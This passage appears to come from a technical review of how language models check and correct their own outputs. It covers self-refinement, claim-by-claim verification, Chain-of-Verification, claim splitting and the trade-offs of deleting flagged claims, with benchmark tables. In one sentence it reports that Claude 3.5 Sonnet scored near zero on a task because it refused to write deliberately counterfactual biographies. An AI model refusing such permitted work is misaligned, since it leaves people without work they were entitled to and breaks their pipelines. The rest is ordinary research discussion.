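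Two of the five tasks, the game of 24 and word sorting, contributed almost 19 of the 24 points that GPT-4o-mini gained, while checkmate accuracy rose by less than three points. The general prompt also isn't entirely general, because it reminds the model about the priority of operators and the need for parentheses, both of which matter in the game of 24.

Task-specific criteria do not always help. On the game of 24, o3-mini went from 86.7% correct to zero after using its own checklist. The checklist method did better in its developers' own tests, which Wan and colleagues reprint. In those tests, GPT-4o's score on a broad set of tasks rose slightly with a checklist, from 55.4 to 56.2, and fell to 47.1 with Self-Refine, which uses a general request for feedback. This is one of the more direct comparisons between the two kinds of prompt, but it concerns final answers, and a model rather than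 a person wrote the criteria.

A cheaper variant reuses one description many times. Wan and colleagues took a description that had helped GPT-4o-mini correct an answer and gave it to smaller models as a template. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 28% on its first answers, 44% with descriptions it wrote itself, and 62% with the template added. A developer could have a strong model write one description for each subtask and give it to a cheaper model on every run. But the researchers had to know which corrections had succeeded to choose the template, so a developer would need some examples with known answers. Nobody has shown a similar gain in removing unsupported facts, where the model has to delete material instead of finding a solution.

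### The same instructions in the first prompt

Self-Thought raises a problem that affects most research on self-correction. For the competition problems, the first prompt did little more than ask for an answer, while the second stage gave detailed instructions about restrictions, structure and format. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions rather than from reconsidering the problem. A variant that used the instructions to produce an answer directly, without first writing a separate description, did worse than the full method on these problems. This suggests that the instructions alone don't explain all of the improvement, but each of the two sets has only 30 problems.

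*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on self-correction, mostly from before June 2024, and found that many studies had started from needlessly poor first answers. In work on harmful text, for example, researchers asked the model to remove harmful content from its answer without having first told it to avoid such content. In the original Self-Refine study, some of the first prompts contained wrongly labelled examples, while the correction prompts had suitable instructions. Other studies told the model whether its answer was right, which a real application can't do.

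Kamoi and colleagues propose starting from the "best-possible" first answer, which means giving the first prompt every useful instruction and source that the correction will have. Under that condition, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback it had written in response to a prompt. They make an exception for answers that consist of separate parts. If a model names several politicians born in New York, it can check each name individually, which is easier than producing the list. A list of claims also consists of separate parts, so the survey's negative finding applies less strongly to it than to a maths solution.

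The objection is especially important for task-specific correction, because the more a correction prompt explains, the more it may contain that the first prompt lacked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain first prompt leaves ten unsupported claims in a set of lists and that a task-specific correction reduces them to three. The apparent gain is seven. If the restriction in the correction prompt would have reduced the ten to four when placed in the first prompt, the correction contributed only one. With q for the number of unsupported claims, the calculation is:

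q(draft) − q(corrected) = [q(draft) − q(restricted draft)] + [q(restricted draft) − q(corrected)]

The first bracket is the value of stating the rule, and the second is what the correction adds beyond that. Strictly, the corrected version should also start from the restricted draft, because that is the draft a careful developer would have. A fair test of the two kinds of wording on the pump list would then need four runs:

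| First prompt | Correction prompt | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| "List what is known about the pump" | None | Starting point |
| The same, plus "Include only what the note states or directly implies, and do not guess at causes" | None | The effect of the restriction |
| The restricted prompt | "Remove anything that the input does not support" | The effect of a general second check |
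| The restricted prompt | "Remove any cause, date or history that the note does not give" | The effect of naming the task's likely errors |

All four runs should include the note, and the score should count both supported claims that were removed and unsupported claims that remained. Otherwise a prompt could score best by deleting half the list. Kamoi and colleagues would also want a comparison at equal compute, since a correction uses at least one extra call. That call could instead produce another draft, and with several drafts a program could keep only the claims that appear in most of them.

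This standard is stricter than some developers need. If another company supplies the first step and nobody can edit its prompt, a correction that makes up for poor instructions is still useful. Kamoi and colleagues accept this, and distinguish whether a model can improve its best work from whether the final output beats other methods. They also hold that the failure of a weak correction prompt is poor evidence against correction, so a fair test needs strong wording in both the initial prompt and the correction prompt.

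### How well models keep to given claims

A correction is needed only when a model disobeys a restriction in the first prompt. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models obey such restrictions. Each task gives the model an instruction and a set of short, separate claims. The model must write a text, such as a biography or an answer to a question, without adding anything the claims don't support.

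The benchmark has two settings. In the full setting, the text must include every given claim, so omissions also count as errors. In the partial setting, which includes summaries, the model may choose the relevant claims but may not add new ones. A program splits each finished text into claims, and a language model compares them with the given claims. Precision is the share of claims in the text that match a given claim, and recall is the share of given claims that appear in the text. The full setting uses F1, which combines precision and recall, while the partial setting uses only precision.

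| Model | Full setting: average F1 | Full setting: texts without any error | Partial setting: average precision | Partial setting: texts without any addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 16.3% | 86.2% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 49.5% |

The averages can be high even when few texts are perfect, because a single error makes a text imperfect. GPT-4o made no errors in 47.3% of simple explanations with about 12 given claims each, but in only 7.7% of biographies with about 50. The measured shares of perfect texts are probably somewhat too low, since a single mistake by the automatic checker also makes a text count as imperfect.

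The partial setting measures unsupported facts better because it ignores omissions. Even there, about a third of GPT-4o's texts contained at least one addition, despite an explicit instruction and a set of claims with no duplicates or contradictions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that a well-written first prompt can leave unsupported additions for a second check to find. They don't show whether a correction prompt would catch them, because He and colleagues did not ask the models to correct their texts.

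Models followed the claims least when the claims contradicted what the models had learned in training. One set of tasks attributed the facts of one famous person's life to another, for example describing Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 fell to 74.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0%, largely because it refused to write false biographies. Refusing is sensible for a public answer, but it would break a pipeline that processes a novel or a set of test records.

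He and colleagues also tried a four-step pipeline on requests such as naming politicians born in a certain place. Llama 3.3 70B drafted an answer, wrote questions to check it, and answered each question several times, keeping the claims that won a majority. A second model then wrote the final answer from the surviving claims alone. With the first three steps unchanged, a web search confirmed between 53.4% and 86.0% of the claims in the final answers, depending on which model wrote those answers. The highest share came from an eight-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to keep to the claims it was given. The same model without that training reached 65.9%.

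The scores measure whether facts are true, not whether they are supported, but they are directly relevant to corrected subtask outputs. Even a list with no unsupported facts can lead to a bad final answer if the model doesn't keep to it at the next step, so the restriction belongs in the prompt that produces the list and in every prompt that uses it.

### Uneven gains and extra cost

The strongest argument for a general prompt is that a developer can run it everywhere, but the same procedure can help one task and harm another. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared eleven correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Four of them use prompts alone, without outside tools or extra training. RCI asks the model to criticize and improve its answer, CoVe has it write and answer questions that check the draft, and Self-Refine is the method described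 above. Reflexion has the model evaluate its answer and revise it using its own feedback. Its developers meant it to work with outside tools, which Tie and colleagues give as the reason for its losses without them. The table gives the average change in percentage points across several models:

| Method | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | Hard science questions (GPQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
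|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | −3.67 | +1.42 | +0.54 | −5.25 |
| CoVe | −1.42 | +18.85 | +5.77 | +4.25 |
| Self-Refine | +1.10 | +22.13 | +5.28 | Not tested |
| Reflexion, without tools | −16.07 | +0.69 | −18.82 | Not tested |

The large gains on GPQA should be treated with caution. The average score before correction was 18.56%, below the 25% or so that guessing would give on GPQA's usual four options. This suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers, and correction may have fixed that problem instead of faulty reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues warn about weak starting points of this kind. The paper's text also gives CoVe's gain as 23.24 points, which doesn't match the table.

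Models that already reason at length before answering gained little from correction. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues place in this group, stayed close to its original scores on most tasks, while correction took more time. All the tasks have right or wrong answers, and none tests whether an input document supports the answer.

Correction also uses more text and more calls. On 150 competition maths problems, Tie and colleagues measured:

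| Method | Average tokens (pieces of text the model processes) | Calls to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no correction | 1,804 | 1.0 | 69.5% |
| RCI | 1,780 | 1.2 | 70.2% |
| CoVe | 2,019 | 1.0 | 75.0% |

CoVe raised accuracy by 6.5 points while using about two and a half times the tokens. RCI used almost as many tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. A pipeline uses these extra tokens at every step, including steps where the draft was already right. HalluClean adds three prompts after each output, and a fourth if it finds an error.

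Running a correction prompt on drafts that are already right adds cost and can also make them wrong. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Tie and colleagues found that CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers but made 7.5% of right ones wrong. The change in accuracy is therefore 0.408e − 0.075(1 − e), where e is the share of answers that are wrong before correction. This is positive only when e is above about 16%. Correction would raise accuracy by about seven points if 30% of the answers at a step are wrong, but lower it by about five points if only 5% are.

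The figures come from hard reasoning questions, and the rates may be quite different when a model checks a list against a note. But the calculation applies to any correction prompt, and it weakens the case for running one after every step without first measuring how often each step goes wrong.

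## Checking a draft claim by claim against the input

A correction does less harm to good drafts if it runs only after a check has found an error. In George and Stuhlmüller's Factored Verification, the model judges each claim in a draft separately and revises the draft only if at least one claim fails. The tests used finished summaries rather than intermediate outputs, but the model had the source text in its prompt, as it would with the pump list.

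### The four steps of Factored Verification

1. Split: the model lists all the claims in the draft.
2. Judge: in a separate call for each claim, the model receives the claim and its source, writes a critique, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supports the claim.
3. Join: a program puts the critiques of the failed claims together.
4. Revise: the model receives those critiques, each next to the sentence it concerns, and rewrites the draft. The prompt tells it to keep everything else the same.

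If every claim passes the check, the draft stays as it is. George and Stuhlmüller explain in a blog post about the method that this prevents the model from "correcting" true statements.

For the pump list, the second step takes six calls, each containing the engineer's note and one claim. The model judges the 2009 installation date without seeing the accurate claims around it, because they might make the date look reliable. Each claim must name the pump instead of using "it". A claim that the note supports only in part counts as a "No". A "No" doesn't determine whether the model should delete, shorten or replace the claim.

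In the main test, a model read eight abstracts of academic papers for each of 200 questions that people had typed into Elicit, then wrote a summary with citations. To save model calls, George and Stuhlmüller treated each sentence as one claim, checked only sentences with a citation, and gave the judge only the abstracts that the sentence cited. The judge then has less text to search and can catch a finding credited to the wrong paper, but the method misses unsupported claims in sentences without citations.

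One summary correctly reported that immigration had reduced waiting times for outpatient referrals, then added that policies affecting the population could therefore influence waiting times and costs. GPT-4's critique flagged the addition as a possibly reasonable inference that the abstract didn't directly support. Claim 5, that the worn seal caused the shutdown, is the same kind of error.

### From single claims to a whole summary

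Many benchmarks label whole summaries, so the method also needs a score for the summary. If Pᵢ is the model's probability that the source supports claim i, the probability that it supports all n claims is:

P(summary) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. A long summary therefore scores worse than a short one even if each of its claims is just as well supported. George and Stuhlmüller also assume, for simplicity, that the claims are independent, but a judge that misreads the sentence about the seal could get both claims 2 and 5 wrong.

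The paper's text classifies a summary as hallucinated if P(summary), the probability that the summary is supported, exceeds a threshold θ. The inequality appears to be reversed, since a low probability of support indicates a hallucination. The intended rule must be P(summary) < θ.

With GPT-4, the probability for each claim came from the likelihood that the model's next word would be "Yes". ChatGPT didn't provide these likelihoods, so each of its answers counted as 1 or 0. The product is then 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise.

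In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), a language model splits the text into claims, and a small classifier gives each claim a score sᵢ, which is the strongest support found in any passage of the source minus the strongest contradiction. The hallucination score is 1 − (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n), where the nth root keeps longer texts from being penalized for having more claims. The system flags a text that scores above 0.5. One claim with a score of zero or less is enough to flag the whole text.

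Because of the root, a text with ten claims at 0.95 gets the same score as one with twenty, but the root can also let an invented detail pass. The note neither supports nor contradicts the installation date, so that claim might score 0.02. If the text has one other claim, at 0.9, the hallucination score is 0.87, well above the cutoff. If it has nine other claims at 0.9, the score is only 0.38, and the text passes.

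A correction uses the separate verdicts, so it needs neither formula. But the multiplication still shows a risk. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, a list of ten supported claims has about a 60% chance of passing without a flag, and about 40% of such lists would be sent for revision unnecessarily.

### Separate calls or one call

George and Stuhlmüller measured the accuracy of the check on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination written by ChatGPT. They used 4,000 items for the test. These are the shares that each method classified correctly:

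| Method | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after a few examples, without reasoning | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| List and check every claim in one call | 63.3% | Not tested |
| Factored Verification, separate calls | 71.2% | 76.2% |

ChatGPT scored 7.9 points higher when the procedure was split into separate calls than when it ran in one call. GPT-4 scored only 0.7 points higher with separate calls than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a difference that could be chance even with 4,000 items. GPT-4's score of 30.9% is below the 50% expected from guessing. George and Stuhlmüller suspect this was caused by a peculiarity of the prompt, which they had copied from the benchmark's developers.

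Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on HaluEval, with one call for each sentence of the summary. Accuracy rose from 64.3% with step-by-step reasoning to 75.6% for GPT-3.5, and from 76.1% to 79.0% for GPT-4. Their figures for GPT-4 also determine the two error rates, counted per summary:

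| Method, GPT-4 | Hallucinated summaries detected | False alarms on faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 48.8% | 3.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.7% | 6.5% |
| Sentence by sentence | 70.0% | 12.0% |

Compared with step-by-step reasoning, checking each sentence found many more hallucinations but nearly doubled the false alarm rate. More false alarms are expected, because every extra verdict is another chance to wrongly flag a faithful summary.

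Zhang and colleagues argue that separate calls help because the model has less of its own earlier text in its context as it writes. Suppose the input is C tokens long and the model writes k answers of r tokens each. In a single call, an average of C + (kr − 1)/2 tokens precede each new token. In separate calls, the average is C + (r − 1)²/(2r). For ten answers of 50 tokens, these averages are about C + 250 and C + 24. The difference is large when the input is a three-sentence note, but only about 4% of the total when it is a 5,000-token article. By this argument, separate calls should help most when each one also contains a shorter source, as when George and Stuhlmüller used only the cited abstracts. Length isn't the only possible reason, because even a short earlier answer can mislead the model.

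### What the corrections achieved

George and Stuhlmüller first tried a general self-critique on the academic summaries. GPT-4 received all the abstracts and its summary, wrote feedback on the factual accuracy of the whole summary, and then revised it. The average number of reported hallucinations per summary rose from 1.55 to 2.13. With claim-by-claim critiques, GPT-4's average fell from 1.26 to 0.69.

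The two starting figures differ because they come from different judges, the models that count hallucinations before and after revision. The 1.55 is GPT-4's count alone, while the paper describes the 1.26 as an average of GPT-4's and ChatGPT's counts. That average looks slightly off, because the appendix gives 1.55 and 0.84 for GPT-4's unrevised summaries, which average about 1.20. The mean of 1.55 and 0.97 is exactly 1.26, and 0.97 belongs to ChatGPT's summaries, so the average probably includes a figure from the wrong row.

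A fairer comparison uses GPT-4 as writer, critic and judge throughout. Claim-by-claim critiques reduced the count from 1.55 to 0.51, while the general critique raised it to 2.13. But splitting isn't the only difference between the two methods. The general prompt demanded "a VERY harsh long and detailed piece of feedback", and GPT-4 had no option to leave a good summary unchanged.

The choice of judge also changes the result. The appendix gives these average counts of reported hallucinations:

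| Writer of the summary | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.51 | Not reported |

When ChatGPT corrected its own summaries, the count fell by a third with ChatGPT as the judge but rose by 10% with GPT-4 as the judge. Across the table, the count fell by 32% to 67% whenever the same model was both critic and judge. With different models in the two roles, the change ranged from a 23% fall to a 10% rise.

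This isn't surprising, since the judge repeats nearly the same check as the critic. A revision that satisfies ChatGPT's objections will tend to pass ChatGPT's next check, even if the objections were mistaken. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, so its low counts for its own corrections may be partly accurate. But a developer who wants to know whether a correction prompt works should have people, or at least a different model, do the counting.

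George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all of its "supported" verdicts and 66% of its "unsupported" ones, so about a third of the critiques flagged a sentence that needed no repair. To correct for this, they multiplied all the reported counts by two-thirds, which changes GPT-4's drop from 1.26 to 0.69 into a drop from 0.84 to 0.46. This assumes that the flags were equally reliable before and after revision, which nobody checked.

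The perfect agreement on "supported" verdicts is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to the blog post, people at first missed more than half of the real hallucinations in the sample and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. So some of the claims that both GPT-4 and the readers passed may have been unsupported. The experiment also didn't count supported claims that disappeared during revision.

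### Questions that hide the draft

Chain-of-Verification, called CoVe in the comparison by Tie and colleagues, also splits a check into small parts. The model writes a draft, plans questions that would test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023, *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*). One draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

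The variants differ in what the model can see while it answers:

| Variant | How the model answers the questions | Draft visible while answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | In the same call that plans them | Yes |
| Two-step | All together in a second call | No |
| Factored | In a separate call for each question | No, and neither are the other answers |
| Factor and revise | As in the factored variant, followed by a call for each question that compares the answer with the draft | Only during the comparison |

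Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these variants on final answers by Llama 65B. For two sets of list questions, one built from Wikidata and one from Wikipedia categories, they measured the share of listed names that were correct. For biographies, they used FActScore, the share of facts that a checking model could confirm from Wikipedia.

| Method | Wikidata lists | Wikipedia category lists | Biographies |
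|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helps because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. The clearest evidence is the move from the joint to the two-step variant, which raised scores on the lists by seven and six points. Answering each question in its own call made little further difference, lowering one score by four points and raising the other by one. Each set has only about 55 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, these results support hiding the draft more strongly than making a separate call for every claim.

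A narrow question is also easier to answer than a request for a whole list, as Kamoi and colleagues argue. Llama answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly, but only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were correct. The two figures measure performance on different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the draft.

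The wording of the questions also mattered. On the category lists, 22% of names were correct with open questions in separate calls, compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions that contained the claim. In informal tests, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained. The judge in Factored Verification isn't given the rest of the draft, but it also answers yes-or-no questions that contain the claim.

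A check on the pump list could instead use open questions, such as "What reason, if any, does the note give for switching off the pump?" The words "if any" matter because a question that assumes a reason may lead the model to supply one. A closed question such as "Was the pump switched off because of the seal?" suggests an answer and encourages the model to agree with it. A second call can then compare the answer to the open question with claim 5, as in the factor-and-revise variant.

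Checking also removed some correct facts. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step variant cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their confirmed facts. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score gives roughly 9.3 confirmed facts in the first draft and 8.8 after factor and revise, while unconfirmed facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

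All of these tests relied on the model's memory, with no source document in the prompt. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may therefore confirm wrong answers in specialized fields. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), four models used Chain-of-Verification from memory on chemistry and materials questions, and their answers didn't get meaningfully better. For the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, 29.5% of answers were wrong with the method and 31.3% without it.

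The evidence from Chain-of-Verification applies only in part to the pump list, because every check question would come with the note. Chain-of-Verification shows that seeing the draft can bias an answer drawn from memory, but a model that can also see the correct sentence in the note may be less likely to copy its own mistake.

Checking can also remove every claim. In the pipeline that He and colleagues built on Chain-of-Verification, the model answered each check question five times, and in a few cases no claims remained. The researchers left those cases out of their results. A developer can't leave them out, so the next step needs an instruction for what to do when the list of claims is empty.

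### Errors made while splitting

Each verdict depends on the claims that the splitter produces. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, describe three ways for a split to go wrong: it can miss part of a sentence, add something the sentence never stated, or leave several facts joined together. Suppose a draft about the pump contains the sentence "The pump was switched off because of a worn seal":

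| Splitting error | What the splitter returns | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | "The pump was switched off" and "The seal was worn" | Both pass, and nobody checks the invented cause |
| Added content | "Lopez switched off the pump" | The judge flags a claim that the draft never made |
| Too little splitting | The whole sentence | The judge may pass it because most of it matches the note |

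The first error is the most serious, because the judge can get every verdict right and still miss the hallucination. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) makes the same point about claim checking in general. As an example of the third error, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models often accepted a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

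*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures for these errors. Soundness is the share of the smaller claims that follow from the original sentence. Completeness is 1 if the claims together cover everything in the sentence, and 0 otherwise. The first row of the table has a soundness of 1 but a completeness of 0.

Wanner and colleagues used several methods to split the same biographies, written by 12 models about 500 people, into claims. The average number of valid claims per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and the biographies' factual scores also varied. Methods with the same worked examples but different instructions gave similar results, which suggests that good examples matter more than the exact wording of the instructions.

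People and models also split text into claims differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those cases.

Splitting claims further isn't always better. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that trivial claims can inflate a score. In the pump list, four of the six claims are supported, or 67%. Adding four trivial claims, such as "There is a pump", would raise this to 80% without removing an error.

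Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each smaller claim with the original sentence and dropping any that the sentence doesn't support. With their best method, this removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 claims per biography. This check filters out added content but can't restore missing content, which requires checking whether the claims cover the whole sentence.

A splitter can also silently correct a mistake, which would hide it from the judge. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore tell their splitter to copy claims word for word. Leaving the note out of the splitting prompt may also help, because the model then can't correct a wrong date to match the note before the judge checks it.

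The pump list avoids most of these problems because its claims are already short and numbered. When a developer controls the format of a subtask output, asking for such a list from the start is simpler than splitting a paragraph afterwards. Linked reasoning is harder to check claim by claim, since the errors may lie in words like "because" and "therefore", and splitting a sentence into separate claims removes those words.

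### Evidence from newer models

It is unclear whether separate calls still help with current models. The gains were already small for GPT-4, and *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change when GPT-4 checked each part of a claim separately rather than the whole claim at once. Claims usually had two to four parts, so separate checks multiplied the time and cost by two to four. *FaithLens* reports the same rise in cost when GPT-4.1 split the claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* cites research in which splitting helped weak checking models more than strong ones.

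Newer systems often keep the claim-by-claim procedure but fit it into one call. *VeriFastScore* (2025) combines splitting and checking to save time. In *VERDI* (2026), the model lists the claims, gives each a verdict such as "verified", "fabricated" or "not found", then makes an overall judgment. A program compares any quotations in the model's reasoning with the source and accepts a match if at least 80% of the words overlap. A similar program could reject a KEEP verdict on the pump list if the supporting quotation doesn't appear in the note.

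Eliav and colleagues tested whether claim-by-claim instructions help within a single call. Their prompt instructs the model to split a statement, find evidence for or against each part, and accept the statement only if the source supports every part. They compared it with a simple request for a verdict, using model-written statements, answers and summaries. The prompt raised accuracy by an average of 3.76 points for four reasoning models, which think at length before answering. The gain was 3.13 points for o4-mini and 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became slightly less accurate on one of the three sets. Four models without such reasoning gained about half as much on average and did worse on summaries.

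Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared similar instructions using newer models, again in single calls. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Some candidates contained common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, while others were correct but left out half of it. Accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Misconceptions, claim by claim | Misconceptions, whole answer | Omissions, claim by claim | Omissions, whole answer |
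|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 69.8% |

On misconceptions, checking an answer claim by claim worked at least as well as judging it whole, but the differences were clear only for Sonnet and Gemini. Opus was already right in 97% of cases, which left little room for improvement. The test covered contradictions, not added details such as the installation date, so it provides little evidence about the errors that are hardest to rule out.

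Judges do poorly on omissions with this method because they check only the claims in the draft and have no list of what it leaves out. When Zhang had the judge split the reference instead and look for each part in the answer, Opus reached 97.5% on omissions. For a corrected pump list, the equivalent check goes through the note fact by fact and would show whether the shutdown is still in the list.

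None of these single-call comparisons measures the value of checking in a separate call. *VeriHarness* (2026), on checking the results of long tasks, gives reasons to expect a benefit. Even when the same model writes and checks the work, it can focus on particular claims during the check and look up evidence it missed while writing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical analysis of systems with several AI agents, assumes that a checker in a fresh context repeats fewer of the writer's errors than one that continues the same conversation, but calls this assumption "plausible and not established". Testing it would require running the same checking prompt on the same drafts, once in the original conversation and once in a new one.

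One fresh call that requires a verdict and a quotation for each claim is a sensible starting point for a short list and a current model. Separate calls are worth testing when the list is long, the model is small, or each claim has its own source, as in the academic summaries.

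## Deleting unsupported claims without losing supported ones

Nearly every check flags some supported claims by mistake. If the model deletes everything the check flags, how many supported claims it loses depends on the quality of both the draft and the check.

### The arithmetic of deletion

Let p be the share of claims in a draft that the task input supports, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. If the model deletes every flagged claim and changes nothing else, the supported share afterwards is:

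p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The draft also loses a share f of its supported claims.

Suppose a set of lists contains 100 claims, 90 of them supported, and the correction deletes 7 of the 10 unsupported claims (d = 0.7) and 9 of the 90 supported ones (f = 0.1). Of the 84 claims left, 81 are supported, so the supported share rises from 90% to 96.4%, even though 9 of the 16 deletions were mistakes.

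The supported share rises whenever d is greater than f, so it is a poor guide to whether a correction did more good than harm. If f were 0.6, the correction would delete 54 supported claims along with the same 7 unsupported ones, and the share would still rise, to 92.3%.

Wrong deletions outnumber right ones when pf is greater than (1 − p)d. The break-even false alarm rate is therefore d(1 − p)/p. For a check that detects 70% of unsupported claims, it falls quickly as the draft improves:

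| Supported share of the draft | Break-even false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 7.8% |
| 95% | 3.7% |
| 98% | 1.4% |

A correction prompt that helped with an older model's drafts may therefore do net harm after the developer switches to a model that makes fewer mistakes. The comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A developer who thinks leaving in one unsupported claim is as harmful as deleting two supported ones would compare pf with 2(1 − p)d, and deleting would then be the better choice in the example above.

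*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a system detected real errors and how often it wrongly flagged correct citations. The system checks answers about scanned documents. Each claim in an answer cites a page, and the system reads both the page image and the text that software extracted from it. Two annotators helped establish a test set of 1,909 wrong citations and 450 correct ones. With Gemini as the model, the system detected 97.7% of the wrong citations and falsely flagged 5.5% of the correct ones. Given only the extracted text, it detected 99.7% but falsely flagged 43.8%, because the text often lacked details visible on the page.

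Applied to 100 claims of which 90 are supported, those rates would give:

| What the check reads | Unsupported claims deleted | Supported claims deleted | Supported share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 9.8 of 10 | 5.0 of 90 | 99.7% |
| Text only | 10.0 of 10 | 39.4 of 90 | 99.9% |

The text-only check would look slightly better if judged only by the share of claims that are supported. The projection assumes that the rates stay the same in a better draft, but Qian and colleagues did not test this.

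### Pruning an extracted list

Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, tested deletion on lists taken from medical texts, which resemble subtask outputs more closely than summaries do. Their pipeline calls the same model for four steps:

1. Extract: the model lists the items the task asks for, such as diagnoses.
2. Find omissions: it looks for items that the list has missed.
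3. Quote evidence: it finds a passage in the text for each item.
4. Prune: it uses those passages to remove items that are wrong.

In the paper's example, the first step finds only hypertension, and the second adds a right adrenal mass and liver fibrosis. The last step removes liver fibrosis because the passage quoted as evidence for it says doctors had ruled it out.

To find out what each step contributed, Gero and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to test different combinations of steps on lists of medication names. They calculated precision and recall by comparing the listed names with those human annotators marked.

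| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Extraction and omissions | 0.881 | 0.946 |
| Extraction and pruning | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Full pipeline | 0.942 | 0.928 |

Pruning made the list more accurate but less complete. If the scores are treated as simple counts, pruning removed about 31% of the wrong names and 1.3% of the right ones. These are estimates, because the published scores are averages. For a draft of this quality and a detection rate of 31%, the break-even false alarm rate is about 2.3%, so the estimated rate of 1.3% is well below it.

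The full pipeline had the same recall as the first extraction, but it may not have kept the same names. It searches for omissions before it prunes, so it can't restore a name that pruning wrongly removes. It can only make up for the loss with other names that the first extraction missed. This order would be risky on the pump list. The search for omissions would find the shutdown in claim 4, and if pruning then deleted that claim, no later step would restore it. Moving the search to the end, or repeating it there, seems sensible, but Gero and colleagues did not test that.

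Pruning doesn't always reduce recall. On a second task, assigning diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries, pruning alone raised GPT-4's precision from 0.544 to 0.557 and left recall almost unchanged, moving it from 0.448 to 0.451. Most of the improvement came from the search for omissions, which raised recall to 0.501. When Gero and colleagues combined all the steps into one large prompt, the results were slightly worse than with plain extraction.

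The quotations also make deletions easier to review, because a reviewer who sees a deleted item beside its quotation can quickly tell whether the deletion was right. In a separate test, 93% of the passages GPT-4 quoted overlapped with passages that people had marked as relevant.

### Claims that the source does not mention

A check can find that the source supports a claim, that it contradicts the claim, or that it does neither. Published systems treat the last case differently:

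| System | Source for the check | Contradicted claim | Claim the source does not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | Retrieved documents | Correct | Keep |
| Cardiology pipeline | Retrieved guideline passages | Rewrite | Keep |
| AtomCite | The supplied document | Remove | Remove, unless a nearby page supports it |

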